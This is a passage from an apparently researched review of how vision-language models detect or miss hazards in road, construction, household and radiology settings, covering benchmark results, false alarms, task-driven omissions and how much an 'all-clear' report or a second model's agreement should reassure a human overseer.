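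Commercial models were not much better. The precision and recall in the paper's table imply false-alarm rates of about 54% for GPT-4o, 55% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 66% for Claude Sonnet 4, although the paper's text gives 38–42% for the three. The researchers also collected 25 pairs of real photographs, each with one emergency and one safe scene. GPT-4o missed two emergencies and called 11 safe scenes dangerous, while Claude Sonnet 4 missed none and called 19 safe scenes dangerous.

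All 17 models were wrong about the same seven safe scenes. The models mistook ketchup for blood, and thought a storm on a drive-in cinema screen and a flood on a poster were real. People sometimes make similar mistakes. In October 2023, firefighters in New York and Seoul responded to reported fires that turned out to be videos of fireplaces. In most of their errors, though, the models identified the objects correctly but exaggerated the risk. One warned that a child might choke on a shirt.

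These results are the opposite of what a prior for ordinary scenes would produce, but they fit a prior that favours danger, in the way that Gemini 3 Pro's prior favoured disease. Pictures of flames or blood usually show real danger, so a model may learn to expect it and give too little weight to signs that it isn't real, such as the edge of a cinema screen. Choi and colleagues suggest this explanation, and also that safety training may penalise misses more heavily than false alarms, but they tested neither idea.

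Because the researchers chose safe scenes that resembled emergencies, their false-alarm rates do not apply to ordinary scenes. But the choice of images cannot fully explain the false alarms. *SafetyALFRED* (2026), a benchmark of household tasks, reports that nearly all models identified risks in more than half of the scenes with no added hazard. In both tests, the question raised the possibility of danger. A model that only describes a scene may raise fewer false alarms but miss more hazards.

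The balance between false alarms and misses also depends on the instructions. When Choi and colleagues told four models to choose "dangerous" only for a clear and immediate risk, false alarms fell and misses rose. They also looked for the best decision threshold for some models and concluded that false alarms still dominated. But their figures for one of them, InternVL3-8B, imply about 18 false alarms per 100 safe scenes and 37 misses per 100 dangerous ones. A different threshold can therefore change which error is more common without making the model good at telling safe scenes from dangerous ones.

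Separating hazards from anomalies may help more. Indukuri and colleagues tried their prompts on the same 200 generated images, and the version with brief instructions was more accurate on average than the original safe-or-dangerous question. But that version also used a stricter definition of a hazard, as something that would realistically cause immediate harm, which may explain some or all of the improvement.

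### Dramatic cues and familiar settings

Zhou's study of construction sites shows in more detail how a cue can produce a false alarm. In 355 scenes with an excavator, Zhou pasted the same worker either close to the machine or well away from it, and also kept a version with no worker. The models' task was to classify whether the visible worker was close enough to be struck. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "hazard" for 85% of the scenes with a nearby worker, 76% of those with a distant one and 11% of those with none. InternVL3.5-8B answered "hazard" for every scene, including those with no worker.

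Zhou separates the effect of the worker's position from everything else in the scene with a simple formula:

score = b + Δ × r

The score is the log odds of "hazard" over "safe", so the model answers "hazard" when the score is above zero. The variable r is 0 for a distant worker and 1 for a nearby one, b is the average score with a distant worker, and Δ is the average increase when the worker moves close. For Qwen, b was 0.68 and Δ was 0.62, so even with a distant worker the odds averaged about 2 to 1 in favour of "hazard". For InternVL, b was 8.03 and Δ was only 1.03, so the worker's position could hardly affect the answer.

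The models encoded the position better than their answers suggest. A probe of Qwen's internal states ranked a randomly chosen near scene above a randomly chosen far one 82% of the time, compared with 68% for the model's own score. These errors therefore look like prior overrides, with the prior favouring danger. In 140 unedited photographs, each showing workers and an excavator, Qwen flagged 65 of 70 violations of the safety rule but labelled only eight of 70 safe scenes as safe. The probe did no better than chance on these photographs, so it is unclear whether the model encodes distance well in real scenes.

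A worker beside an excavator is a common hazard, and Qwen caught most cases of it. A model can still notice a common danger if the picture contains things it associates with harm. False alarms arise when such things are conspicuous but safety depends on a less obvious detail, such as the distance between them. In *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models* (2026), for example, a model called a laboratory hazardous because it had a biological waste container, although the hazard would have been storing the waste improperly.

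Models are more likely to miss a danger when nothing conspicuous signals it and the setting looks normal. In *SafetyALFRED*, models recognised fires easily but had trouble with misused appliances and tripping hazards. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) found a similar problem in videos of household robots. In the least severe incidents, where the signs of risk were subtle, Qwen3-VL-30B overlooked the relevant object 65.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 did so 48.0% of the time. In the most severe incidents, models overlooked objects less often but more often failed to anticipate the consequences.

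Some rare hazards are dramatic, such as fire on the carriageway, and a model may well report them. A manhole without its cover is also rare, but the road around it looks normal and nothing dramatic draws attention to it. The argument that learned expectations make perception reports fail is much stronger for hazards like the manhole.

One model can make both kinds of error. Qwen raised false alarms about most of Zhou's distant workers and missed 15% of the nearby ones. The direction of a model's errors can also change with viewing conditions. *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* (Richards, 2026) tested CLIP, which matches images with text but does not write reports. Richards compared 2,000 road images with phrases such as "road debris on the street" and "a clear lane ahead", and recorded whether degrading an image changed which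 kind of phrase fitted best.

| Change to the image | Hazard became clear | Clear became hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 20.1% | 4.2% |
| Low light | 12.0% | 3.4% |
| Heavy image compression | 10.2% | 0.7% |
| Fog | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Part of the image covered | 2.5% | 15.3% |

The percentages are shares of all images and measure changes from CLIP's classification of the clean image, which may have been wrong. Still, they show that no single correction would suit all conditions. A lower threshold for reporting hazards would catch some of the hazards missed because of motion blur, but it would cause more false alarms when something blocked part of the view.

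### Rare in the world and rare in the training data

Rickshaws are rare on most European roads but common in Dhaka. A model trained mainly on Western roads may therefore assign a low probability to ordinary traffic in Bangladesh. A scene's rarity in the training data affects the learned prior, and so whether the model misinterprets the scene. How often such scenes occur depends on where the model is used.

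In *BD-HazardVLM*, Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on 500 images of roads in Bangladesh. The researchers labelled each image with its main hazard, how severe it was, and whether the risk was immediate or *latent*, meaning it might develop later. A typical latent hazard is a pedestrian partly hidden behind a vehicle, or a bus that blocks the view ahead. A major hazard appeared in 445 of the images, and 404 of these hazards were latent.

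Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and MiniCPM-V-4.6 judged whether a hazard was present with 88.0–89.2% accuracy. A program that always answered "hazard" would have scored 89.0%. High accuracy on this question is therefore almost no evidence that the models can tell hazardous scenes from safe ones, and it could come from the same tendency to report hazards that gave poor results on Choi and colleagues' safe scenes. Al Maruf and colleagues present one of the 55 images without a major hazard as typical of the errors, and all three models reported a major hazard in it.

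The models did much worse on more detailed questions. InternVL3-8B was the best at judging severity, with 61.2% accuracy, but it rated most scenes as medium and recognised none of the 58 high-severity cases. Qwen recognised three of the 58 and MiniCPM 13, although MiniCPM also rated too many other scenes as highly severe. MiniCPM never classified a risk as latent, so it was wrong about the timing of all 404 latent hazards. A model can therefore report that a hazard exists without conveying how serious it is or that it has yet to develop.

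Qwen named an unfamiliar vehicle (a rickshaw or similar three-wheeler) as the main hazard in 426 images, while the annotators did so in only 205. In one high-severity scene, the models focused on a rickshaw when the main danger was to a pedestrian. The prompt may have contributed to this, because it described the setting as mixed traffic in Bangladesh and listed rickshaws among the possible hazards.

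The study does not show that unfamiliar training data caused the errors, because Al Maruf and colleagues did not examine the models' training data or run the same test on Western roads. They compressed two of the models to fit in memory, which may have reduced those models' accuracy. Larger models might do better. The researchers chose the images for variety, so 89% is not the share of real road scenes in Bangladesh that contain a hazard.

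The labels are uncertain too. Four undergraduates each labelled a quarter of the images. Two of them then reviewed the whole set, including their own work, but no image had two independent labels. Judging severity and timing from a single frame is partly subjective, and without independent labels there is no way to tell how often careful people would agree. Occasional labelling errors could more easily explain a small difference in accuracy than the complete failure on high-severity cases.

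### A robotaxi in smoke

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi encountered a rare hazard, an active fire scene obscured by heavy smoke and not closed off with traffic cones. The vehicle entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which Zoox filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. It reversed with guidance from a remote employee, and firefighters or other responders then placed cones across two of the three lanes. Zoox identified no injuries. It concluded that its software might fail to detect and respond to heavy smoke, and by 15 July it had released an update for all 105 affected vehicles.

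Zoox called this the only event of its kind it had experienced. But The Star's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that the regulator had documented multiple cases of robotaxis driving into active emergency scenes. Both statements can be true, because thick smoke across a road may be very rare for a fleet of 105 vehicles, while emergency scenes of all kinds are more common in city driving. Estimates of how much harm comes from rare hazards will depend on which category researchers count.

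The recall report describes what the vehicle did and mentions neither a VLM nor any description in words, so the case is not evidence about verbal reports. A VLM shown the same scene might have reported the smoke immediately. It might also have reported the danger and still driven badly. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), a benchmark of household hazards, gives an example in which GPT-6 Astra recognised a risk but did not act safely when it controlled a robot.

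## Road hazards and unexpected events in video

A road hazard is often an event, such as a car drifting into the wrong lane, which a single frame may not reveal. A model that reports on video has to recognise events as well as objects. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *EventHallusion*, found that two widely used models recognised the objects in a set of videos about as well as people did, but were far worse than people at recognising the events.

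A report can get an event wrong by *substitution* or *omission*. In a substitution, the report describes a typical event in place of the real one. For example, two early video models reported that people were riding a bicycle just because the video showed a person and a bicycle. In an omission, the report describes the rest of the scene but leaves out the event.

If a model's description omits an event, a reader who has only that description will assume that nothing happened. A substitution gives them a false account, which may be reassuring or alarming. It also suggests that the model filled in the event from a learned prior, whereas an omission may occur because the model could not recognize the event, treated it as unimportant, or was instructed to report something else.

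### A benchmark of rare road events

Manalu and colleagues tested 25 models on DashBench, a set of 1,709 dashcam clips. Collections of dashcam footage consist mostly of crashes, because people tend to save it to document accidents. In MM-AU, the main source for DashBench, 93.6% of the clips show collisions. The researchers therefore sampled the collisions evenly across 46 types and added rare non-collision events from MM-AU and social media. The resulting set has 890 collisions and 819 other events, including animals on the road, cars running red lights and loads falling from vehicles.

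Each model received 16 evenly spaced frames per clip, or about two per second for the average clip of 7.7 seconds. The researchers kept a clip only if the event was unambiguous from those 16 frames, without sound or narration, so a careful person could identify the event from the same input.

OpenAI's o3 drafted a one-sentence description of each event from three frames and the name of the event's category. A person corrected the draft against all the frames, and three reviewers had to agree on the result. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each tested model's answer with this description and accepted it only if the cause of the danger, the road users involved and the timing all matched. Agreement between its judgments and those of human reviewers was 0.96, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

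The researchers asked about every clip in five ways. The table gives the share of correct answers for two commercial models, two of the largest open ones and the best of seven models trained specifically on driving data. The last column shows how often each model answered yes when asked whether a clip contained an unusual or dangerous event.

| Model | What is unusual? | What is dangerous? | Describe in detail | Explain the yes-or-no answer | Find the corner case, with a definition | Answered yes |
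|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.0% | 36.9% | 31.2% | 46.5% | 39.2% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.4% | 35.3% | 29.8% | 39.6% | 35.0% | 94.9% |
| Qwen3-VL (235 billion parameters) | 18.7% | 20.2% | 16.8% | 25.9% | 21.7% | 72.0% |
| InternVL3.5 (241 billion parameters) | 19.3% | 12.8% | 11.5% | 19.1% | 17.6% | 76.4% |
| LLaVA-OV-RS (driving specialist) | 6.1% | 14.9% | 11.6% | – | 7.5% | – |

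No model explained more than half of the events correctly under any prompt. Size helped only a little. Qwen3-VL with 235 billion parameters averaged 20.7% over the five prompts, compared with 18.5% for the version with 8 billion. The models specialized for driving did worst, but they are all small, which may explain part of the gap.

Newer models may score higher. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and the study includes none of the frontier models released in the second half of 2026.

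### Alarms with the wrong explanation

An answer can mention danger and still count as wrong, so these scores are not miss rates. In one clip, a pedestrian steps in front of the car at night. InternVL3.5 reported a cyclist without lights suddenly crossing the road and advised caution. DeepSeek-V3 marked this answer wrong, although a driver who heard it would probably have braked. The strict standard makes sense for testing whether a model understands an event, but it overstates how often a report would leave a driver unwarned.

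On the yes-or-no question, GPT-5 labelled 97.8% of the clips as containing an unusual or dangerous event, but it explained only 46.5% correctly. It therefore flagged an event but explained it wrongly or incompletely in at least 51% of the clips, and flagged nothing in only about 2%. Similarly, the models that Al Maruf and colleagues tested on roads in Bangladesh recognised hazards but did not reliably identify the details.

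The 97.8% figure doesn't measure false alarms, because DashBench contains no clips of normal driving. The prompt also encouraged reports of a hazard. It offered "a normal road situation" as a possibility, but then asked what unusual or dangerous event was happening.

Manalu and colleagues illustrate the errors with examples but do not count each kind. In one example, a motorbike rides towards the camera against traffic. CrashChat, a specialist driving model, described the street, the pedestrians' clothes and the clouds, but left out the motorbike's direction. For a similar clip, Gemini 3 Flash reported that a white car was making an illegal U-turn, when the car was driving normally. It replaced the real hazard with an invented one rather than describing a typical scene.

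Several models described collisions as near misses. When a car drove into the side of a tram, GLM-4.1V-Thinking reported a likely near-collision and added that these were common in busy, wet conditions. A learned prior seems to have driven this substitution, because close calls are more common than crashes. But the moment of impact can fall between two frames half a second apart, and Manalu and colleagues suggest that models may fail to locate it. Both explanations could be true if the model detected no clear contact and reported the more common outcome.

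Some substitutions come from the prompt. Given a video of a motorbike hitting a car door that had just opened, LLaVA-NeXT-Video described a car running a red light and hitting another vehicle. The prompt had defined a corner case and given three examples, one of which was a car running a red light. The model probably repeated that example, in which case its expectation came from the prompt and not from what it had learned about roads.

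### What the question brings out

GPT-5's accuracy on the same frames ranged from 20.0% to 46.5%, depending on the prompt. In at least 15% of the clips, GPT-5 explained the event correctly after the yes-or-no question but left it out or got it wrong in its detailed description. These clips account for about a third of all the events it explained correctly. Some of this difference could be luck, since a model that has to name a danger will sometimes guess right. Still, the result suggests that an open description conveys less than the model can extract from the video.

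GPT-5 performed especially badly with the word "unusual". Some of the events are not very unusual. In 134 clips, the event category is another vehicle overtaking the car with the camera. A model could detect the overtaking, classify it as normal and search for something stranger. Gemini 3 Flash did almost equally well with "unusual" and "dangerous", so the effect of a word also depends on the model.

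Zhang and colleagues' EventHallusion showed a gap between answering questions and describing before DashBench did. Some of its videos show rare events, such as a woman falling off a paddle board, that either fill the whole clip or interrupt ordinary activity. Others show ordinary events and are paired with questions about things that did not happen. GPT-4o answered 91.9% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, but only 48.0% of its free descriptions were correct.

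The two figures do not cover the same items. *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, lists 409 yes-or-no questions across all three groups but only 302 descriptions, none from the third group. GPT-4o answered every question in that group correctly, which raised its yes-or-no score. The table shows the two groups that had both tests.

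| Videos | Yes-or-no questions | Free descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rare event throughout | 83.3% | 58.7% |
| Rare event among ordinary ones | 92.8% | 42.0% |
| Both groups together | about 89% | 48.0% |

The gap is therefore real, although yes-or-no questions are easier. A guess has a good chance of being right, and the question often names the event or mentions that something unexpected may have happened. The videos that mix rare and ordinary events are the most informative. GPT-4o did better on yes-or-no questions about these videos than on those about videos with a rare event throughout, but its descriptions of them were worse. We would expect this pattern if the descriptions covered the ordinary activity and left out the interruption.

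A model can also miss most anomalies when the prompt asks about them only in general terms. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to label short surveillance clips 1 if they contained anomalous human behaviour and 0 if they did not. With one of the prompts and three-second clips, the model detected 4.5% of the anomalous clips and raised no false alarms. When the researchers added a list of the kinds of anomaly in the dataset, it detected 53.3%, and 81% of its alarms were correct.

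Much of this apparently strong prior for normal scenes may be a disagreement about what counts as an anomaly. As Yao and colleagues note, running is normal in a park and suspicious in a restricted area. A model that does not know the local rules may see someone running and reasonably answer 0. From the list, the model could learn both what to look for and what the dataset's makers meant by "anomaly". With the list, it also caught more of the anomalous clips when they were longer: 36.1% at one second, 46.5% at two seconds and 53.3% at three.

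The surveillance model usually reported that nothing was wrong, while GPT-5 nearly always reported that something was. The models differ, but their prompts also favoured opposite answers. The surveillance model was instructed to treat routine behaviour as normal, while GPT-5 was asked which dangerous event was happening. A yes or no from such a system is hard to interpret without knowing the exact question.

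### Expectation, perception or too few frames

Having too few frames explains only a small part of the models' errors. Manalu and colleagues tested this on the 823 clips in which the event takes up less than half the time, by taking all 16 frames from the event itself. GPT-5's average over the five prompts rose from 34.4% to 38.2%, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 33.7% to 38.0%. Three small open models gained between 0.8 and 2.0 points. Taking 32 frames from the event instead of 16 did not improve GPT-5's average further.

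However, trimming lowered scores on the question about what was unusual, by 1.2 points for GPT-5 and 4.4 for the small Qwen3-VL. Manalu and colleagues suggest that models need the ordinary footage around an event to judge that it is out of place.

The results by category suggest that perception matters more than rarity. Manalu and colleagues published them for the small Qwen3-VL, combining all five prompts.

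| Event | Clips | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Animal on or near the road | 12 | 63.3% |
| Truck out of control | 66 | 39.1% |
| Dangerous lane change or merging | 44 | 16.4% |
| Car hits car | 30 | 9.3% |
| Car drives against the traffic | 36 | 1.7% |
| Dangerous overtaking | 17 | 0% |

A single frame is enough to show a rare sight like an animal on the road, but a car driving against the traffic can look ordinary in every frame. Often only its movement or its position on the road shows that it is going the wrong way. Learned priors probably also contribute to models missing such a car. Sethuraman and colleagues point out that priors can replace observation, as when a model describes a reversed video as if it were playing forwards. In the same way, a model that relies on how cars usually drive will miss the wrong-way driver.

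Another way to test for the influence of priors is to subtract them. Manalu and colleagues tried three methods broadly of this kind on InternVL3.5-8B, which averaged 8.6% without them. One used contrastive decoding to favour words that the full set of frames made more likely than the middle frame alone did, which raised the average to 9.0%. Another compared the frames with a shuffled copy and reached 9.8%. The third had the model describe the clip and then answer with that description available, which lowered the average to 7.2%. Even the largest gain means little, because the unmodified model averaged 10.8% in a separate check of the scoring.

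If the model had encoded the events well and a prior had overridden them, the subtraction should have recovered more. The failure therefore points to weak perception, but the evidence comes only from a small model that did poorly under every prompt. GPT-5 may be different, since its sensitivity to wording suggests that it extracts more than it reports, but nobody outside OpenAI can run the same test on it.

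DashBench also has no comparison with ordinary events. A model that scores 31% on descriptions of rare events might do little better on a routine lane change if the judge required the same precision. *Black Swan* (2024), a benchmark of surprising videos, allows a rough comparison because it separates out the questions about events that people could not guess until they had seen the whole video. GPT-4o answered 57.0% of these correctly and 67.1% of the others. Five other models scored between 4.5 and 8.7 points lower on the unpredictable events. The gap is consistent but modest, and some of it may arise because unpredictable events are also harder to see.

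Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *NOAH*, inserted clips from one video into another to test whether models leave out events that do not fit the story. They made 9,000 videos from 1,000 originals, varying where the clip appeared and how closely it resembled the rest. In one example, a model describing a vacuum-cleaner advertisement left out a noise meter, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that the meter interrupted the story. Errors increased when models received fewer frames.

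However, the open models also left out more than half of the events that belonged to the original videos. A model that omits so many ordinary events would omit many unexpected ones even without a prior for coherent stories, so only the additional omissions of clips that do not fit can count as evidence of that prior. Similarly, a description of a road scene may leave out a falling ladder just because models compress several seconds of video into a few sentences and leave out most of what happened.

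### Safety signals omitted because of the task

A model can also fully register a danger but leave it out of its report because its instructions direct it elsewhere. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) compares this with *inattentional blindness*, in which people who concentrate on one thing fail to notice another in plain view. In a well-known experiment, researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla into a chest scan, and 83% of the radiologists searching the scan for nodules did not report it.

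Shin measures the effect by giving a model the same input twice, once with an open instruction and once with a narrow task:

inattentional gap = share of signals reported under the open instruction − share reported under the narrow task

A signal counts as evidence of suppression only if the model reports it under the open instruction. This condition separates omissions caused by the task from failures to understand the input.

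The main experiment used written descriptions of 64 radiology cases, so the models did not have to interpret any images. Each case described a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When Shin asked for all significant findings, the four models reported the dangerous one almost every time. When asked for a detailed assessment of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the dangerous finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o-mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When told to report only the nodule, no model reported the dangerous finding in any of the cases.

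The last result shows that the models follow instructions more than it shows that they fail to see findings. The request for a detailed assessment is more informative because it did not forbid the models to mention anything. The exact rates are uncertain because the language models that judged the answers read only the first 1,500 characters and could have missed findings mentioned near the end. When Shin repeated the test three weeks later and had the judges read the full answers, the two GPT-4o models still reported the dangerous finding in only 19–20% of cases, although they completed the nodule assessment in about 90%.

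Shin also tested 36 driving scenes, again described in text. When asked to report the status of the vehicle ahead, the models still mentioned a second hazard, such as a child entering the road, in 58–97% of scenes. When told to report only that vehicle, they mentioned the second hazard in 8–33%. Omission was less common than in radiology, perhaps because a child in the road is a more obvious danger. Neither result measures how well a model would detect such a hazard in video.

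In a further experiment that did use images, Shin placed a yellow star or a faint disc on chest images and asked models either to count the pairs of ribs or to describe everything they saw. GPT-4o mentioned the star in 96% of its descriptions and never while counting ribs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it in 88% of its descriptions and 54% of its answers when counting ribs. The test used only 12 source images, including two duplicates and two pictures that were not X-rays. A star is also not a hazard, and when GPT-4o described images freely, it reported an artificial object in 36% of those that had none. But it made no such false reports while counting ribs, so the narrow task clearly limited what it reported.

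More capable models did not consistently do better. Shin gave 24 of the radiology cases to three flagship models. GPT-5 never mentioned the dangerous finding under either narrow instruction, although many of its answers were unusable because it had used up its output limit on reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83–96%, and still did so in 96% of cases when told that any such mention would count as a failure. Shin suggests that developers differ in how much weight their training gives to following instructions and to reporting dangers, but could not check this without access to the training.

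Answer length may also matter. One narrow question about the nodule produced answers averaging 189 characters, which almost never mentioned the dangerous finding. As Shin added questions about the nodule, the answers grew longer and the Claude models began to mention the finding again, but the OpenAI models did not. None of DashBench's prompts set a competing task, so the inattentional gap cannot explain most of its errors. But its system prompt asked for concise answers of no more than 250 words, which may have led the models to omit some details.

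An omission caused by the task is easier to repair than one caused by poor perception, because the information is still available. Shin gave GPT-4o-mini's reports and the original descriptions to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and asked it to flag any critical findings the reports had left out. Together, the two models reported the dangerous finding in all 24 cases, compared with none for GPT-4o-mini alone. In 24 similar cases without a dangerous finding, the second model raised three false alerts. Checking reports against video would be harder, because the second model could miss the same event as the first.

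### A model trained to warn

Training a model specifically to warn of danger makes it much more likely to do so. Wang, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Observe Before You Alert*, present VLAlert, a system that uses dashboard camera video to decide once a second whether to stay silent, observe or alert the driver. Observing delays the decision and changes which frames the system processes next.

The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-4B on 80,221 moments from 6,406 clips. The model learned to write a short note of the safety evidence in each frame, such as a truck ahead braking hard, followed by one of the three actions. The researchers then trained small additional networks to use the model's internal states while it wrote these notes to estimate the danger and choose an action. The driver receives only an alert, so the study tests the warnings, not the accuracy of the descriptions.

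The untuned comparison was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with a written prompt. The table compares the two systems on three sets of videos. The figures in the last two rows are approximate and are calculated from the published precision and accuracy scores.

| Measure | VLAlert | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated roadside collisions preceded by an alert | 88.9% | 2.1% |
| Human takeovers with an alert in the five seconds before | 88.7% | 3.2% |
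| Mixed videos: moments flagged in the five seconds before an incident | 71% | 30% |
| Mixed videos: other moments flagged | 41% | 19% |

The first two rows make the advantage look larger than it is. Every roadside clip ends in a collision, so a system that sounded an alert all the time would score 100%. The 221 takeover clips have the same limitation, since in each one a driver took control from an assistance system after perceiving a danger.

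In the mixed videos, some of which contain no incident, VLAlert also flagged about twice as many moments outside the five seconds before an incident as Gemini did. Only 18.8% of all the moments it flagged fell within those five seconds, compared with 17.3% for Gemini. Its higher detection rate therefore comes partly from warning more often. The systems can be compared regardless of their warning thresholds by the chance that each rates a random dangerous moment as more dangerous than a random other one. This was 69% for VLAlert and 57% for Gemini, where guessing would give 50%. Training improved the ability to recognise danger, but by much less than the roadside test suggests.

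The threshold may also explain much of Gemini's 2.1%. In the roadside test, its answer counted as an alert only if it gave alerting the highest probability of the three actions. On the mixed videos, where each system had its own threshold, Gemini flagged at least one moment in 71% of the videos with an incident. Its prompt also reserved alerts for a collision that was imminent or in progress, whereas VLAlert was trained to warn up to five seconds ahead. The untuned model may therefore have detected some of the danger but not rated it urgent enough for an alert.

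The comparison does not isolate the effect of training, because the two systems use different underlying models and the researchers did not report results for the untuned Qwen3-VL-4B. The kind of training also seems to matter. The specialist models in DashBench had also trained on driving data, mostly to describe traffic or answer questions about it, but they explained rare events worse than many general models did. VLAlert trained on the moments before accidents, with labels for when to warn, but it still alerted in only 21% of simulated single-vehicle crashes. Wang, Li and Zhou attribute this partly to the lack of a second road user in the scene.

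Some of the 41% are early warnings of real hazards, and the system merges repeated alerts, so a driver would not hear an alert for every flagged moment. But incidents are much rarer on ordinary roads than in these videos, where roughly one moment in eight came just before an incident. If only one moment in 1,000 did, and VLAlert still flagged the same share of dangerous moments and the same share of other moments, only about one flagged moment in 580 would precede an incident.

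## What an "all clear" report tells an overseer

Most reports on ordinary roads contain no warning. An *all-clear report* either denies that there is a hazard or describes the scene without mentioning one. The last premise of the argument concerns people who have only the model's words and must decide from an all-clear report whether they can stop watching.

### What an all-clear is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far an all-clear should lower the odds of a hazard:

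odds(hazard | all-clear) = odds(hazard) × miss rate / rate of correct all-clears

The rate of correct all-clears is the share of hazard-free scenes in which the model gives an all-clear.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 scenes contains a hazard, and that the model correctly gives an all-clear in 99% of the others. In a million scenes, it gives about 989,000 correct all-clears. If it misses 5% of the 1,000 hazards, it also gives 50 false all-clears, so the chance of a hazard after an all-clear is about 1 in 19,800. If it misses 90%, it gives 900 false all-clears, and the chance is about 1 in 1,100. That is close to the 1 in 1,000 chance before the report, so an overseer who thought the road worth watching then has no reason to stop after an all-clear.

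The value of an all-clear depends on the ratio of the two rates, so a low miss rate alone is not enough. The table applies the formula to results from three earlier tests: Sethuraman and colleagues' lane changes, Zhou's building sites, and Indukuri and colleagues' generated scenes. A lane change is not itself a hazard, but the calculation is the same for any event.

| Model and test | Miss rate | Correct all-clears | An all-clear multiplies the odds by |
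|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, lane changes | 80% | 87% | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, lane changes | 85% | 83% | 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, worker near or far from an excavator | 15% | 24% | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with worked examples, generated scenes | 12% | 81% | 0.15 |
| GPT-4.1 with brief instructions, generated scenes | 5% | 57% | 0.09 |

A report that no lane change happened is almost worthless as evidence. On the building sites, Qwen missed only 15% of hazards but raised so many false alarms that an all-clear cut the odds of a hazard by only about a third. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash did much better on the generated scenes, where an all-clear cut the odds to between a seventh and an eleventh of their earlier value. Their prompts asked about danger directly. An open description that mentions no hazard is probably weaker evidence, since models leave out many events that they can report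 when asked.

### When the average miss rate misleads

An overseer who knows a model's average miss rate will probably apply it to every all-clear. Suppose that, of the 1,000 hazards, the model misses five of the 950 typical ones and 45 of the 50 atypical ones. The average miss rate and the overall risk after an all-clear are still 5% and about 1 in 19,800, respectively.

The overseer underestimates the risk of an atypical hazard by a factor of about 18. Before the report, that risk was 1 in 20,000. The overseer applies the 5% miss rate and concludes that an all-clear cuts it to about 1 in 400,000, but it falls only to about 1 in 22,000.

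The average holds for scenes drawn at random from the same mix of hazards, but the mix can change. After a storm, half of the hazards on a road might be atypical, such as fallen cables. The same model would then miss about 45% of all hazards. Even if hazards were no more frequent than before, an all-clear would lower the risk only to about 1 in 2,200. The report would be worded the same as before the storm.

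Averages can also hide differences within a single encounter. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested ORION, a driving model that describes the scene before it plans a path. In simulation, ORION mentioned a pedestrian standing in its lane in only 25% of cases at 10–20 metres, but in every case within 10 metres. It almost always mentioned a stopped car blocking the lane, at any distance. An all-clear from ORION would therefore be much stronger evidence that no stopped car is blocking the lane than that no pedestrian is standing 15 metres ahead.

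### A second model's agreement

An overseer who doubts an all-clear can ask another model. How much its agreement adds depends on how often both models miss the same hazard:

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁)) × √(m₂(1 − m₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the models' misses, which is zero if they are independent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula for language models that judge the same written claims. If one model misjudges 10% of false claims and the other misjudges 5%, both will misjudge 0.5% of them if their errors are independent. In the worst case, the less accurate model makes every error the other makes, and both misjudge 5%. At a correlation of 0.25, the average the researchers found for models' text answers, both misjudge about 2.1%.

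Learned priors can produce a much higher correlation. Suppose a second model also misses five of the 950 typical hazards and 45 of the 50 atypical ones, and that the two models' misses are independent within each group. Both will then miss about 41 of the atypical hazards (0.9 × 0.9 = 81%) and almost none of the typical ones. Adding the second model reduces the number of missed hazards from 50 to 41, but an overseer who squared the 5% average would expect two or three. If false alarms are also independent, two all-clears lower the risk of a hazard to about 1 in 24,000, not the 1 in 390,000 the overseer would have calculated.

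Choosing models from different developers may not solve this. Gorbett and colleagues used probes of models' internal states to compare pairs from the same model family with pairs from different families. With one kind of probe, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but cut shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors, so better models may not provide more independent second opinions.

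Studies of VLMs have found similar overlap. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared three leading models on everyday questions about photographs. In each pair, both models were wrong on 32–37% of the questions that at least one got wrong. If the two make the same number of errors, this means about half of each model's errors are shared. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) found that 17 VLMs from eight families were equivalent to only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On 1.5–6.5% of questions, the majority was wrong even though the best model was right. These studies used general questions about images, so the overlap for missed hazards could be larger or smaller.

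Ma and colleagues found that six models agreed on less than 80% of their prior answers, which they gave without seeing the images. This figure measures whether the models expect the same thing. It doesn't show how often they make the same mistake once they have the image, so it can't establish that their errors are independent. This is also considerable agreement, since random guesses among four options would match only 25% of the time.

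Suppose two models have the same wrong prior answer on 75% of questions, and each keeps that answer 30% of the time when it gets the image. They will give the same wrong answer to about 7% of all questions if they keep their prior answers independently, and to about 23% if they keep them on the same questions. The 80% finding fits either case. But all the models had the most trouble with questions about science and mathematics, which suggests some overlap in the questions where they keep their prior answers.

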